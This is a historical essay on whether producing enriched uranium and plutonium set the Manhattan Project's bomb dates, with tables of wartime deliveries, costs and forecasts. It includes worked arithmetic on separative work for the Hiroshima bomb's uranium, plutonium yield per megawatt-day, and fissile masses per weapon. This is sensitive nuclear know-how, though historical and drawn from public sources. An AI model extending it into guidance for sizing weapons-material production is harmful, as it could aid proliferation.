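# Fissile material production as the binding constraint on the Manhattan Project

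## What the project had to make, and what a binding constraint is

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States led it, Britain and Canada took part, and Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran it from September 1942. By the summer of 1945 it had produced three bombs. Its scientists exploded one in the New Mexico desert in July, and American aircraft dropped the other two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Most of the project's money and workers went into making two metals: uranium rich in one rare isotope, and plutonium, an element that hardly exists in nature. Historians commonly hold that the supply of these metals determined when the bombs were ready. Whether they are right depends on what else the bombs required, and on what it means for one of several requirements to determine the date.

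### Fission, chain reactions and critical mass

Every uranium atom has 92 protons in its nucleus, which determine its chemistry. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, and about 0.7% is uranium-235, which has 143 neutrons. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron can break a uranium nucleus into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, a refugee from Nazi Germany, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the break released a great deal of energy, and Frisch named the process fission.

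Fission also releases neutrons, a little over two on average by the wartime estimate. These can split more nuclei, which release neutrons in turn, creating a chain reaction. If each fission causes two more, about eighty doublings are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. Operators hold the reaction steady in a reactor, which people in the 1940s called a pile, but in a bomb it grows unchecked.

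A pile can run on natural uranium because a moderator such as graphite slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 very readily. A bomb cannot rely on slow neutrons because, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the US Energy Department's short history, the reaction might not get far before the metal blew itself apart. The bomb therefore needs a material that sustains the reaction with fast neutrons. Uranium-238 cannot do this, but uranium-235 and plutonium-239 can, and these were the project's two fissile materials.

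Even pure fissile material will not explode in a small lump, because too many neutrons escape through the surface before they cause fission. The smallest amount that keeps the reaction going is the critical mass. For a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 it is 46 kg, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). Wartime estimates varied widely. A British report of 1941 used 10 kg, and an American committee in November of that year gave a range of 2 to 100 kg. That range mattered to the people about to order factories, because a plant of a given size would take fifty times as long to produce 100 kg as 2 kg. By March 1943 the physicist Richard Tolman estimated 30 kg, give or take 15, for uranium-235 and about 10 kg for plutonium.

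A bomb needs less fissile metal if a heavy shell reflects escaping neutrons back into the metal, or if the metal is squeezed to a higher density. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium, about 80% of it uranium-235, and the Nagasaki bomb contained roughly 6 kg of plutonium (Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*). The project's physicists never measured a bare critical mass during the war because they lacked the time or the material, according to the *Foreword* (2021) to a collection of papers on the wartime science. They calculated it from tests on smaller or shielded assemblies instead.

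### Two materials, two bombs

One way to get fissile material is to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235 above its natural 0.7%. Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 behave alike in chemical reactions, so the project had to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1%. It built three kinds of plant to do this. Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ions more sharply. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass slightly faster. Thermal diffusion holds a uranium liquid between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter isotope drifts towards the hot side. The last two methods separate very little at each step, so a plant has to repeat the step many times. The project dropped another method, the centrifuge, in November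 1942.

Plutonium is made from uranium-238, the isotope that enrichment discards. Inside a pile, some uranium-238 nuclei absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium-239 within a few days. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium chemically, which is far easier than sorting atoms by weight. But this route requires building a large pile first, and the uranium that comes out of it is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control.

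The simplest bomb is the gun type, which fires one piece of fissile material into another so that together they exceed the critical mass. The project meant to use it for both uranium and plutonium. But plutonium from a pile contains some plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously. These would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully joined, and the bomb would fizzle. In July 1944 the designers gave up the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, in which explosives around a core squeeze it from every side, much faster than a gun could join two pieces. They kept the gun for uranium and trusted it enough to use it without a test explosion. In any case, as Wellerstein notes in *The Manhattan Project*, they did not have enough enriched uranium for one. They were less confident in implosion, and tested it in the desert in July 1945 under the code name Trinity.

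### Three sites and a calendar

The project did most of its work at three sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium, and the army chose the site largely because the Tennessee Valley Authority could supply its electricity. It had an electromagnetic plant, Y-12, a gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, and a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, as well as a small reactor, X-10, that made the project's first gram quantities of plutonium for study. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in bulk in three large reactors cooled by the Columbia River, and extracted it in chemical plants. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, turned the uranium and plutonium from the other two sites into metal, and assembled the weapons. By Wellerstein's count, Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for roughly 80% of the project's money and labour, and Los Alamos for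 about 4% of the money.

The main dates, nearly all from Gosling's chronology, are these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission |
| October 1939 | President Roosevelt sets up a committee on uranium after a letter from Albert Einstein |
| February 1941 | Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovers plutonium |
| July 1941 | A British report that a bomb is feasible reaches Washington |
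| January 1942 | Roosevelt approves the bomb effort |
| 17 September 1942 | The army appoints Groves |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first pile |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants |
| February to August 1943 | Work begins on Y-12, then K-25, then the first Hanford pile |
| April 1943 | Los Alamos begins bomb design |
| 17 July 1944 | Los Alamos abandons the plutonium gun |
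| 27 September 1944 | The first Hanford pile starts up |
| February 1945 | Los Alamos receives its first Hanford plutonium and freezes the design of the uranium gun |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |

Groves was appointed nearly four years after the discovery of fission and less than three years before the bombing of Hiroshima. From 1939 to 1941, the government spent about as much on fission in total as the army spent on the project in six days of 1944.

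Once it had funding, the project ran its tasks in parallel. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth 1945), the government's official account, describes a Chicago laboratory that studied the chemistry of plutonium before anyone had achieved a chain reaction that could make it. On 1 December 1942, one day before Fermi's pile first ran, Groves told DuPont, the chemical company that would build Hanford, to begin design and construction. Because the tasks overlapped, adding up their durations does not give the finishing date.

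### What it means to set a date

A binding constraint is the factor that, if eased while all others stayed the same, would have made the bomb ready sooner. Suppose a bomb needs metal from a factory and a finished design, and work on both starts on the same day. The metal takes 30 months and costs $80 million, while the design takes 33 months and costs $4 million. The bomb is ready after 33 months, so the design is the binding constraint even though it costs far less. Finishing the metal six months sooner would not change that date. Finishing the design one month sooner would make the bomb ready one month sooner, but finishing it six months sooner would save only three months, because the metal would still take 30 months and would have become the constraint.

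The design in this example binds although it costs a twentieth as much, which is about the ratio of Los Alamos's cost to that of the two production sites. A task's cost depends on how many people and how much equipment it uses, but a thousand people can work in the same month, so an expensive task can still be quick. A high cost may even mean that managers paid to finish a task sooner. Groves told the Chicago scientists in October 1942 that time was worth more than money, and he spent accordingly. The project's spending is therefore weak evidence of what determined its schedule. At most it shows where Groves and his advisers expected trouble.

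The real project was more tangled than two tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the bomb as a reference case for later technologies such as AI, drew its prerequisites as a diagram of "and" and "or" (Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). A uranium bomb needs enriched uranium and a gun, and a plutonium bomb needs plutonium and implosion, but a country needs only one of the two bombs to have a bomb. Ord's diagram leaves out time. If one puts it in, each "and" waits for its slowest part and each "or" takes whichever part is ready first:

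*first bomb = the earlier of (the later of uranium and gun) and (the later of plutonium and implosion)*

The constraint that set the date can therefore differ among the three explosions. More enriched uranium in June 1945 could not have brought Trinity forward, because its core was plutonium, and a better implosion design could not have sped up the Hiroshima bomb, which was a gun-type weapon.

If two parts of a project are ready at the same moment, easing either one alone gains nothing, so by the definition above neither binds, though easing both would help. This may have happened on the Manhattan Project. The first plutonium device was tested at Trinity three weeks before Hiroshima, and the last of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb left Oak Ridge in July. Ord remarks that the project finished its first bomb of each kind within three days, which he credits to strict timetabling and a willingness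 to spend, but three days is the gap between the two attacks. Still, a manager who keeps moving money towards whatever is late will tend to make everything finish together, and the better he does this, the harder it is to tell afterwards what held the project up.

The terms in the expression also depend on one another. Los Alamos could not learn that the plutonium gun would fail until X-10 had made plutonium to test. The laboratory needed fissile material to design bombs as well as to build them, so a shortage could slow both.

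### Build time and learning time

Identifying the task that finished last doesn't explain why it took so long, so each later section divides the project's delays into build time and learning time. Build time is the time a step takes even for people who know everything about it. Concrete has to set, uranium has to sit in a pile while plutonium accumulates, and the discharged fuel then has to sit for several weeks, losing much of its radioactivity, before anyone can process it. Learning time is time spent finding out what works, repairing wrong choices or waiting for a decision. As a rough test, a delay is build time if builders who had all the answers on the first day would still have had to wait, and learning time if they would not.

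Time spent learning to run the plants cannot always be separated from time spent accumulating product. In November 1942 the project's leaders took the pile, the calutrons (the machines of the electromagnetic plant) and gaseous diffusion straight to full scale, without the usual pilot plants. Gosling links that choice to "intermittent shutdowns and endless troubleshooting" when the production plants started up. Engineers had to learn in the finished plants during the same months in which they were trying to accumulate product. A month of poor output in 1944 may therefore include both kinds of time, and they can be separated only by examining the details of what went wrong.

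### The candidates

There are four competing explanations for the date of the bombings, and the most common is the production of fissile material. Wellerstein states that production determined the schedule, and elsewhere he calls the fuel a "key chokepoint" for nuclear weapons in general. The *Nuclear Science* paper adds that people on the project always saw production as the greatest challenge. Only the first of these claims is about dates. The greatest challenge can still be overcome in time, and a chokepoint is something a bomb cannot be made without, which is equally true of a working design. The claim about dates initially looks strong for the uranium bomb, since Los Alamos froze the gun design in February 1945 and Oak Ridge did not ship a full bomb's worth of uranium until about the middle of July.

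For the plutonium bomb, the other obvious candidate for the binding constraint is the implosion design. Ord judges that the hard part of that bomb was conceptual and technical, and that getting the plutonium was comparatively simple and cheap. The laboratory gave up on the plutonium gun less than a year before the Trinity test. If the implosion design was ready only just in time, more plutonium would not have made the test any earlier.

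Late political commitment is a different kind of candidate for the binding constraint. Ord counts three years in which a badly managed, poorly funded committee ran the American effort. Work on the plants could not start until someone agreed to pay for them, so a month less delay would in principle have moved every later date up by a month. This makes the delay binding almost by definition. But it is doubtful whether an eager president could have known from the science of 1940 or 1941 which plants to build. By the definitions above, the wait was learning time.

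The last candidate, know-how inside the plants, complicates the first. If the uranium was late mainly because magnet coils shorted, barriers failed and operators were new to machines that nobody had run before, fissile material would still be the binding constraint, in the sense that having more of it would have brought the bomb forward. But much of what limited production would have been a lack of knowledge, and people who knew in 1943 what they knew in 1945 could have produced enough material for a bomb sooner in the same buildings.

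## How much plant a kilogram requires: the physical arithmetic

Published physics and a few facts about the bombs are enough to estimate how large the plants had to be and how long even fully informed engineers would have had to wait for the fissile material.

### Why enrichment takes thousands of steps

Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, rules out any chemical method of enriching uranium because its two isotopes are so alike chemically. Isotopes do behave somewhat differently in some reactions. The effect is large for hydrogen but shrinks as atoms get heavier, and Smyth, in the chapter *General Discussion Of The Separation Of Isotopes*, saw little chance of using it on uranium.

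Gaseous diffusion separates uranium isotopes by exploiting a small difference in the average speed of their molecules. At a given temperature all gas molecules have the same average kinetic energy, so their average speed is inversely proportional to the square root of their mass. The project used uranium hexafluoride, a compound of one uranium atom and six fluorine atoms. Its molecules weigh 349 atomic mass units with uranium-235 and 352 with uranium-238. The square root of 352/349 is 1.0043, so the lighter molecules are only about 0.43% faster on average, and individual speeds vary far more than that. By Smyth's figures, over 49% of the light molecules move no faster than the median heavy molecule.

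A single pass through a barrier can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.0043 at best. That ratio is about 1 to 140 in natural uranium and 4 to 1 at 80% enrichment, so the plant has to multiply it by 560. Because the gains compound, this takes about 1,475 steps at 1.0043 each. Real steps gain less because the first gas through the barrier is the richest in uranium-235. If half the gas passes through, the theoretical gain falls to 1.003 and the number of steps rises to about 2,100. The first experiment on uranium hexafluoride achieved a gain of only 1.0014 per step, which would require about 4,500 steps.

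The half of the gas that does not pass through the barrier still contains useful uranium-235, so the plant pumps it back to the step below. Most of the gas circulates many times before it leaves. In his next chapter, *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, Smyth estimated that the first step might have to force through its barriers 100,000 times the volume of gas that finally comes out at the top. That volume required acres of barrier, with holes no wider than about a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre.

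Electromagnetic separation avoids a long chain of steps because a magnet can sort the two isotopes almost completely in one pass, but it processes material very slowly. Before the war, an ordinary laboratory instrument of this kind handled less than a microgram an hour. Even at a full microgram an hour, it would have needed almost six million years to collect the 51 kg of uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb. Better machines could raise the rate enormously, but the project would still need a great many of them.

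### Separative work

To compare such different machines, engineers need a measure of effort that doesn't depend on the method. They use separative work, which Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces to an unpublished paper by the British physicist Paul Dirac in 1941 and a paper by Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls in 1942. If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, and the share of uranium-235 in each is *f*, *p* and *w*, the formula is:

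*separative work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)*

*where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))*

Fuchs and Peierls justified the function *V* by counting pairs of unlike molecules, an argument that Bernstein admits he cannot follow. A simpler explanation starts with one small step, which shifts the concentration *x* by an amount proportional to *x(1 − x)*, because it can only sort molecules where both kinds are present. When a step splits a batch into a slightly richer half and a slightly poorer one, the gain in *V* is proportional to the square of that shift multiplied by the second derivative of *V*, which is 1/(*x*(1 − *x*))². The factors of *x*(1 − *x*) cancel, so a step adds the same value whether it works on natural uranium or on nearly finished bomb material. Separative work therefore measures how much gas the plant has to put through its steps. It is expressed in kilograms, usually called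 separative work units or SWU.

Take the Hiroshima bomb: 64 kg at 80% uranium-235, made from natural uranium at 0.711%, with 0.3% left in the waste. No uranium-235 disappears along the way, which fixes the feed:

*F = 64 × (0.80 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 12,411 kg*

The waste is then 12,347 kg. The values of *V* are 0.832 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work is 53 + 71,257 − 60,426, or about 10,900 units, which is about 170 units per kilogram of product. The total is modest by today's standards. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, puts the enrichment needed to fuel one large power reactor at 146,000 units a year, so the uranium for the bomb took about as much separative work as four weeks of fuel for such a reactor.

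Most of this work comes early. The same formula gives the position at intermediate stages, again with 0.3% left in the waste:

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium at that level | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 12,400 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 3,000 kg | 5,100 units | 47% |
| 5% | 1,085 kg | 7,800 units | 72% |
| 20% | 260 kg | 9,900 units | 91% |
| 80% | 64 kg | 10,900 units | 100% |

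Nearly half the work goes into reaching 2%, which is useless for a bomb. Holdren similarly finds that enrichment to 5% accounts for 71% of the work of producing 93% uranium. So much of the work comes early because enrichment consists mostly of discarding uranium-238, and by 2% the plant has already discarded three-quarters of the uranium it started with. An enrichment plant is therefore far larger at its early stages than at its late ones. Smyth noted that the best process for the early steps need not be the best for the later ones, but the project was slow to act on this.

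The quantity of uranium needed depends on how much uranium-235 the operators leave in the waste. If the waste contains 0.5% uranium-235 instead of 0.3%, the bomb needs 24 tonnes of natural uranium and 8,700 units of work, which is twice as much uranium and a fifth less work. Ord's figure of about 10 tonnes per bomb would require reducing the waste to 0.2% and doing more work than in the example, but it is probably a round number.

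Bernstein stresses that the formula gives a minimum. A real plant loses some material and mixes streams of different enrichment, which undoes some of the separation. A diffusion plant also has to fill with material, and each stage has to reach its proper enrichment, before operators can draw product from the top. Smyth warned that this could take weeks or months and that planners had to add it to the construction time. Doubling the barrier and pumping at every stage would double production once the plant was running, but the plant would take just as long to fill.

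### Plutonium and heat

Making plutonium requires no isotope separation, but it generates a lot of heat. Each fission in a pile releases about 200 million electron volts, so a megawatt-day of heat requires about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions, which consume roughly a gram of uranium-235. Uranium-235 emits slightly more than two neutrons on average for each one it absorbs. One of them has to sustain the chain reaction, which leaves about one to make plutonium. If every fission led to one atom of plutonium, a megawatt-day would yield 1.07 grams. The usual figure is about 0.9 grams because some neutrons escape or are absorbed by the graphite, water and aluminium.

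The project's own numbers were close to this. *1943 Memorandum Construction* (1943), in which DuPont and the government described the planned Hanford plant, gives 11 million kilowatt-hours per pound of plutonium, or 0.99 grams per megawatt-day. Smyth was more cautious and allowed 500 to 1,500 kilowatts for each gram a day, or 0.7 to 2 grams per megawatt-day.

Hanford was to have three piles of 250 megawatts each. At 0.9 grams per megawatt-day they would make

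*3 × 250 × 0.9 = 675 grams a day*

or about 20 kg a month, enough for three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. DuPont and the government expected less, about a pound a day or 14 kg a month. They probably allowed for shutdowns and losses. Fermi's first pile, which reached 200 watts, would have needed about 90,000 years to make the 6 kg in a single bomb.

A pile's output therefore depends on how fast its operators can remove the heat. Building more piles would have reduced the heat in each, but every pile needed about 200 US tons of very pure uranium metal, and uranium was scarce. So the designers chose to build a few piles and run each at high power. They planned to pump 30,000 gallons of river water a minute through narrow gaps around the fuel in each pile, which would warm the water by about 30 °C at full power. According to OSTI's *reactor operations*, one reactor used nearly as much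 water as a city of a third of a million people.

### From the pile to the metal

Running the piles harder does not eliminate the wait for plutonium. The 1943 plan allowed three months to irradiate the uranium in the pile and two months to cool it under 16 feet of water, after which the chemical plant could dissolve it and extract the plutonium. The first plutonium would therefore appear more than five months after a pile reached full power, however many piles there were. In practice the operators irradiated the fuel for less time. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (Hayes, 2017) gives about six weeks for the first Hanford reactor, which with two months of cooling makes three and a half months. That reactor started in late September 1944 and the first delivery reached Los Alamos in February 1945, four to five months later, so irradiation and cooling account for most of the interval.

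Taking uranium out of a pile sooner leaves less plutonium in each ton, so the chemists have to dissolve more uranium to recover the same amount. A pile running at 250 megawatts makes 6 kg of plutonium, enough for one bomb, in 27 days, but that plutonium is spread through 200 tons of uranium, at about 30 grams per ton. DuPont designed T Plant, one of the extraction plants, to process a ton a day, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*. At that rate, recovering the 6 kg would take 200 days. After three months in the pile, each ton holds about 100 grams, and the same plant needs 60 days to recover 6 kg.

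The designers hoped for still richer fuel, about 250 grams to the ton after three months. Based on the heat figures, a whole pile would take about seven months to reach that average. Operators could come nearer to the three-month goal by discharging the middle of the pile first, where neutrons are densest. Smyth describes a similar compromise in cooling, between extracting plutonium early and letting the radiation die down. A hurried operator could shorten the wait by accepting more dangerous material in the chemical plant. Operators could therefore avoid some of the delay, but not most of it.

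### Sizing a plant for a bomb of unknown mass

These calculations start from the amount of metal in a bomb, and early estimates of it varied widely. Without a reliable estimate, planners could not determine the size of the plants, according to the chapter *Technical Review to August 1944* in the official history of Los Alamos. Smyth reports that in late 1942 the planners thought they would need between a kilogram of plutonium a month and a kilogram a day. At the higher rate, the piles would have to shed about thirty times as much heat as at the lower.

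The first plan for the electromagnetic plant called for about 100 grams of enriched uranium a day, according to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, which covers the history of the calutron. At that rate 15 kg would take five months and 45 kg fifteen. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much fissile material as earlier estimated, so the machines might not produce enough in time even if they worked as planned.

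Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist behind the calutron, responded by lobbying Groves for more and better machines. According to Gosling, Groves left the first four racetracks (oval arrays of calutrons) as they were and approved a four-beam source for the fifth. In September he told the project's oversight committee that he would also put up two new buildings, each with two racetracks of 96 tanks. He agreed to this expansion, which in effect doubled the electromagnetic plant, although he suspected that Los Alamos might later lower its estimate.

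He was partly right. By the spring of 1944 the physicists had discovered that uranium-235 often absorbs a slow neutron without splitting, and that plutonium does so even more often. Their measurements of how many neutrons each material released per slow neutron absorbed had included these wasted absorptions. In a bomb the neutrons are fast and far fewer are wasted, so each absorption would release more neutrons than the physicists had assumed. Their estimates for metal bombs therefore became more optimistic. But the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of enriched uranium, about twice the critical mass that Tolman had estimated in March 1943, and the additional plant was still needed.

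Groves had in effect paid for extra factories because the physics had not been measured well enough. Better measurements in 1942 would have let him choose the right plant size the first time, but the uranium for a gun-type bomb of that design would still have required at least about 10,900 units of separative work. A design that used less uranium would have needed less separative work.

### What the sums leave out

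These calculations do not show when a plant will start working. Once filled, a plant with a capacity of 10,900 units a year could enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb in a year, and one four times as large could do it in three months. Construction time depends on labour, materials and whether the parts work. Smyth judged that by the time uranium became important the main separation methods were already known in principle, and that the remaining problem was "fundamentally technical, not scientific". But only work on barriers could raise the gain per step from the 1.0014 of the first experiment to 1.003, which would cut the number of steps from 4,500 to 2,100.

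In the 1943 memorandum, DuPont had doubted that the plutonium piles would run at full power. Corrosion might block the water channels, and a pile might stop altogether if as few as 15 of the most critically placed of its 1,500 tubes failed. Radioactivity might then prevent repairs for months. Nobody knew whether the by-products of fission would absorb enough neutrons to slow or stop the reaction. With any of these problems, the yield would still be 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, but a pile would make less plutonium because its power would fall, possibly to zero.

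## What was produced, spent and forecast, 1942–1945

The US government kept records of the plants' deliveries secret for decades because a foreign power could have used production rates to estimate the American stockpile. In October 2025 the historian Alex Wellerstein published a reconstruction of those deliveries based on two graphs, one for uranium and one for plutonium, in the *Manhattan District History*, Groves's secret official history of the project. The uranium graph is much more reliable than the plutonium graph.

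### Uranium shipped

The government released the uranium graph on microfilm in 1977. It plots the cumulative weight of uranium-235 shipped to Los Alamos from Y-12, which did the final stage of enrichment. To get the total weight of uranium, Wellerstein divided each reading by the enrichment recorded for that date. It is unclear from the source whether that enrichment is an average of everything shipped so far or applies only to the latest batch. If it applies only to the latest batch, his totals are slightly too low, because earlier batches were less enriched. Each daily rate below is an average over the period since the previous row, and the last column assumes 64 kg per bomb, the amount in the Hiroshima bomb.

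| Date | Enriched uranium shipped (total) | Uranium-235 content | Average rate | Hiroshima-type bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1944 | 5.4 kg | 71% | – | 0.08 |
| 4 March 1945 | 26.4 kg | 77% | 200 g a day | 0.41 |
| 20 May 1945 | 44.6 kg | 80% | 236 g a day | 0.70 |
| 17 July 1945 | 64.3 kg | 82% | 340 g a day | 1.00 |
| 12 August 1945 | 80.8 kg | 83% | 633 g a day | 1.26 |
| 9 September 1945 | 104.4 kg | 85% | 842 g a day | 1.63 |
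| 30 December 1945 | 256.8 kg | 90% | 1,361 g a day | 4.01 |

The Hiroshima bomb used practically all the uranium that Oak Ridge had shipped by 17 July. On 30 July Groves (1945), in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, told George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, that the bomb's final components had reached Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew. Unless the graph reading is off by several kilograms, Los Alamos turned the last of the uranium into finished parts and delivered them to Tinian in about two weeks. It is therefore unlikely that anything except the uranium supply delayed the bomb in its final stage.

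Wellerstein estimates that a second gun-type bomb would not have been ready until mid-September, but his own table suggests a slightly later date. Shipments stood at 104 kg on 9 September and averaged 1.2 kg a day over the next twelve weeks. At that rate they would have reached the 128 kg needed at about the end of the month. Production dipped just after the war, however, so shipments might have reached that total sooner if the war had continued.

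The graph shows when the uranium arrived but not why the rate changed. Shipments averaged 262 grams a day in the three weeks to 25 March, fell to 212 in the four weeks to 20 May, and had tripled by early August. Breakdowns, a shortage of partly enriched feed or the late completion of new machines could each have produced this pattern.

### Plutonium separated

The plutonium graph was harder to recover. When the Energy Department released part of the companion volume in 2014, it blanked out the whole graph. Wellerstein found two other copies in a database of Hanford documents, open to the public since 1991. Both were poor microfilm scans with two curves and no legible labels. He recovered the values by counting pixels, each worth about 1.2 units, and concluded that one curve shows kilograms of plutonium separated at Hanford.

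He could check his curve against two other records. One, a Hanford document, lists shipments of 9.2, 8.6, 9.6 and 8.6 kg for the first four months of 1947, where his curve gives 9.8, 8.4, 8.6 and 6.2 kg. The four-month totals differ by about 8%, but his April figure is more than a quarter lower than the document's. The other is a record of what Los Alamos received. His curve runs about ten days ahead of it, which fits Hanford's practice of sending one truck convoy a week. The cumulative figures are therefore accurate to within perhaps 10% by late 1945. The monthly figures are rougher, and anything below 2 kg is barely larger than the reading error.

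He probably misread the other curve, which he took to be tons of irradiated uranium processed. If he were right, Hanford would have processed 165 tons by the end of 1945 and recovered about 620 grams of plutonium per ton, about two and a half times what its designers had hoped for. The plutonium totals do not depend on this curve.

| End of month, 1945 | Plutonium separated (total) | In that month | Nagasaki-type bombs |
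|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1.6 kg | 0.7 kg | 0.3 |
| May | 8.5 kg | 6.9 kg | 1.4 |
| June | 13.7 kg | 5.2 kg | 2.2 |
| July | 20.2 kg | 6.5 kg | 3.3 |
| August | 32.8 kg | 12.6 kg | 5.3 |
| September | 44.5 kg | 11.7 kg | 7.2 |
| October | 64.6 kg | 20.1 kg | 10.4 |
| November | 86.1 kg | 21.5 kg | 13.9 |
| December | 102.0 kg | 15.9 kg | 16.5 |

The last column assumes 6.2 kg per bomb. Groves's report on the Trinity test gives a similar figure for that device, about 13½ pounds (6.1 kg). The weight is censored in most archival copies of the report, but Wellerstein quotes it in *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

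Hanford's piles could in theory sustain about 20 kg of plutonium a month, but the plant did not separate plutonium at that rate until October 1945. From May to July it separated about a third as much per month. It had still separated enough for one bomb by about 21 May, eight weeks before Trinity, and enough for two by about 22 June, nearly seven weeks before Nagasaki. Some of that time went to transport, turning the plutonium into metal and experiments that also used plutonium. The output figures cannot show how much of the rest Los Alamos spent waiting for plutonium and how much it spent on the unfinished implosion design.

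### Money and labour

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the project's spending through the end of 1945, in dollars of the time.

| Item | Cost | Share of total | Part classed as "plant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | $512 million | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12 (electromagnetic) | $478 million | 25% | 63% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | $199 million | 11% | 62% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
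| Uranium, graphite and other materials | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% | 59% |
| **Total** | **$1,890 million** | **100%** | **73%** |

Adding the $76 million that the air force spent on converting bombers and training crews, as Ord does, barely changes the shares. The accounts do not define "plant". Wellerstein's best guess is that it covers construction and other one-off costs, and it must include more than buildings, since 91% of research falls under it. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the money went on setting up a production system and the rest on running it.

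The labour figures look similar. According to Ord, employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000 people, not counting several thousand soldiers. The whole effort took about 220,000 person-years, two-thirds of them in construction. Conditions were bad and many workers left, so about half a million people worked on the project in all. *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945), a briefing for Secretary of War Henry Stimson, gives figures for April 1945. Oak Ridge still had 32,000 construction workers and 47,000 operators. Hanford, where construction was essentially complete, needed only about 6,500 operators, and Los Alamos employed about 6,100 people.

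Cost was a poor guide to timing for the project's two routes to a bomb. By the end of 1945 the three enrichment plants had cost about $1,005 million and shipped enough uranium for four gun-type bombs, while Hanford had cost $390 million and separated enough plutonium for sixteen bombs. Despite the higher cost of the uranium route, American aircraft dropped the uranium bomb three days before the plutonium bomb.

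Part of the money also paid for insurance against failure. Groves told Stimson that the planners of December 1942 chose several production methods because they expected at least one to meet insurmountable difficulties. None did, so the project paid for all the plants. The heavy water plants were a reserve in case graphite failed in the piles, and the project never used their product on a large scale during the war. Knowing in advance which methods would work might have saved hundreds of millions of dollars, though it might not have saved any time.

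Spending also ran well ahead of output. Ord attributes 51% of the total to 1944. According to Gosling, the project was spending $100 million a month by the middle of that year, while Y-12 kept breaking down, K-25 lacked a usable barrier and Hanford was short of fuel slugs. Oak Ridge had shipped only 5.4 kg of enriched uranium by mid-November. The peak in spending therefore shows when the project was building its plants, but gives little indication of when they would work.

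Cost may also understate the importance of the scientific work. Ord estimates that all of this work made up about 8% of the total, but he argues that the supply of first-rate scientists was nearly fixed, whatever the government was willing to pay. A shortage of scientists could delay a project without appearing in its accounts. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the scientists were necessary to build the bomb but could not have built it alone.

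### The forecasts

The project's leaders made predictions throughout the war that can be compared with what happened. The first important one came in June 1942, when Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's main science adviser, and his colleague James Conant recommended full-scale production. A year later Bush gave the president a new date. From August 1944 Groves made most of the forecasts, including a timetable he gave Marshall that month, which the Department of Energy describes.

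| Forecast made | Expected dates |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | A bomb by early 1944 |
| June 1943 | A bomb by early January 1945 |
| 7 August 1944 | Uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945; implosion bombs between April and June 1945 if experiments went well |
| 30 December 1944 | A bomb in early August 1945 |
| 23 April 1945 | Uranium gun bomb about 1 August; implosion test in early July; implosion bombs from late August |
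| 24 July 1945 | Uranium gun bomb between 1 and 10 August; first implosion bomb about 6 August |
| *What happened* | *Trinity, 16 July; Hiroshima, 6 August; Nagasaki, 9 August* |

During the first year, the expected date of a bomb moved back by about a year, so the project was no closer by its own estimate. Over the next fourteen months, the date slipped by another seven months. After that, the date for the uranium bomb stopped moving, and a forecast made a year ahead was right to within a week.

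The error in the 1942 forecast has two parts, which can be roughly separated using the output table. Bush and Conant assumed that a bomb would need 5 to 10 kg of fissile material. Oak Ridge's shipments passed 10 kg of uranium-235 in about the last week of December 1944, so even on their assumption the uranium would have come most of a year late. The rest of the delay came from the extra uranium for a bomb that needed 64 kg, which Oak Ridge took a little under seven months to ship. The split is only approximate, since Groves enlarged Y-12 in 1943 in response to higher estimates of the material needed, and a project that still expected to need 10 kg would have had fewer machines.

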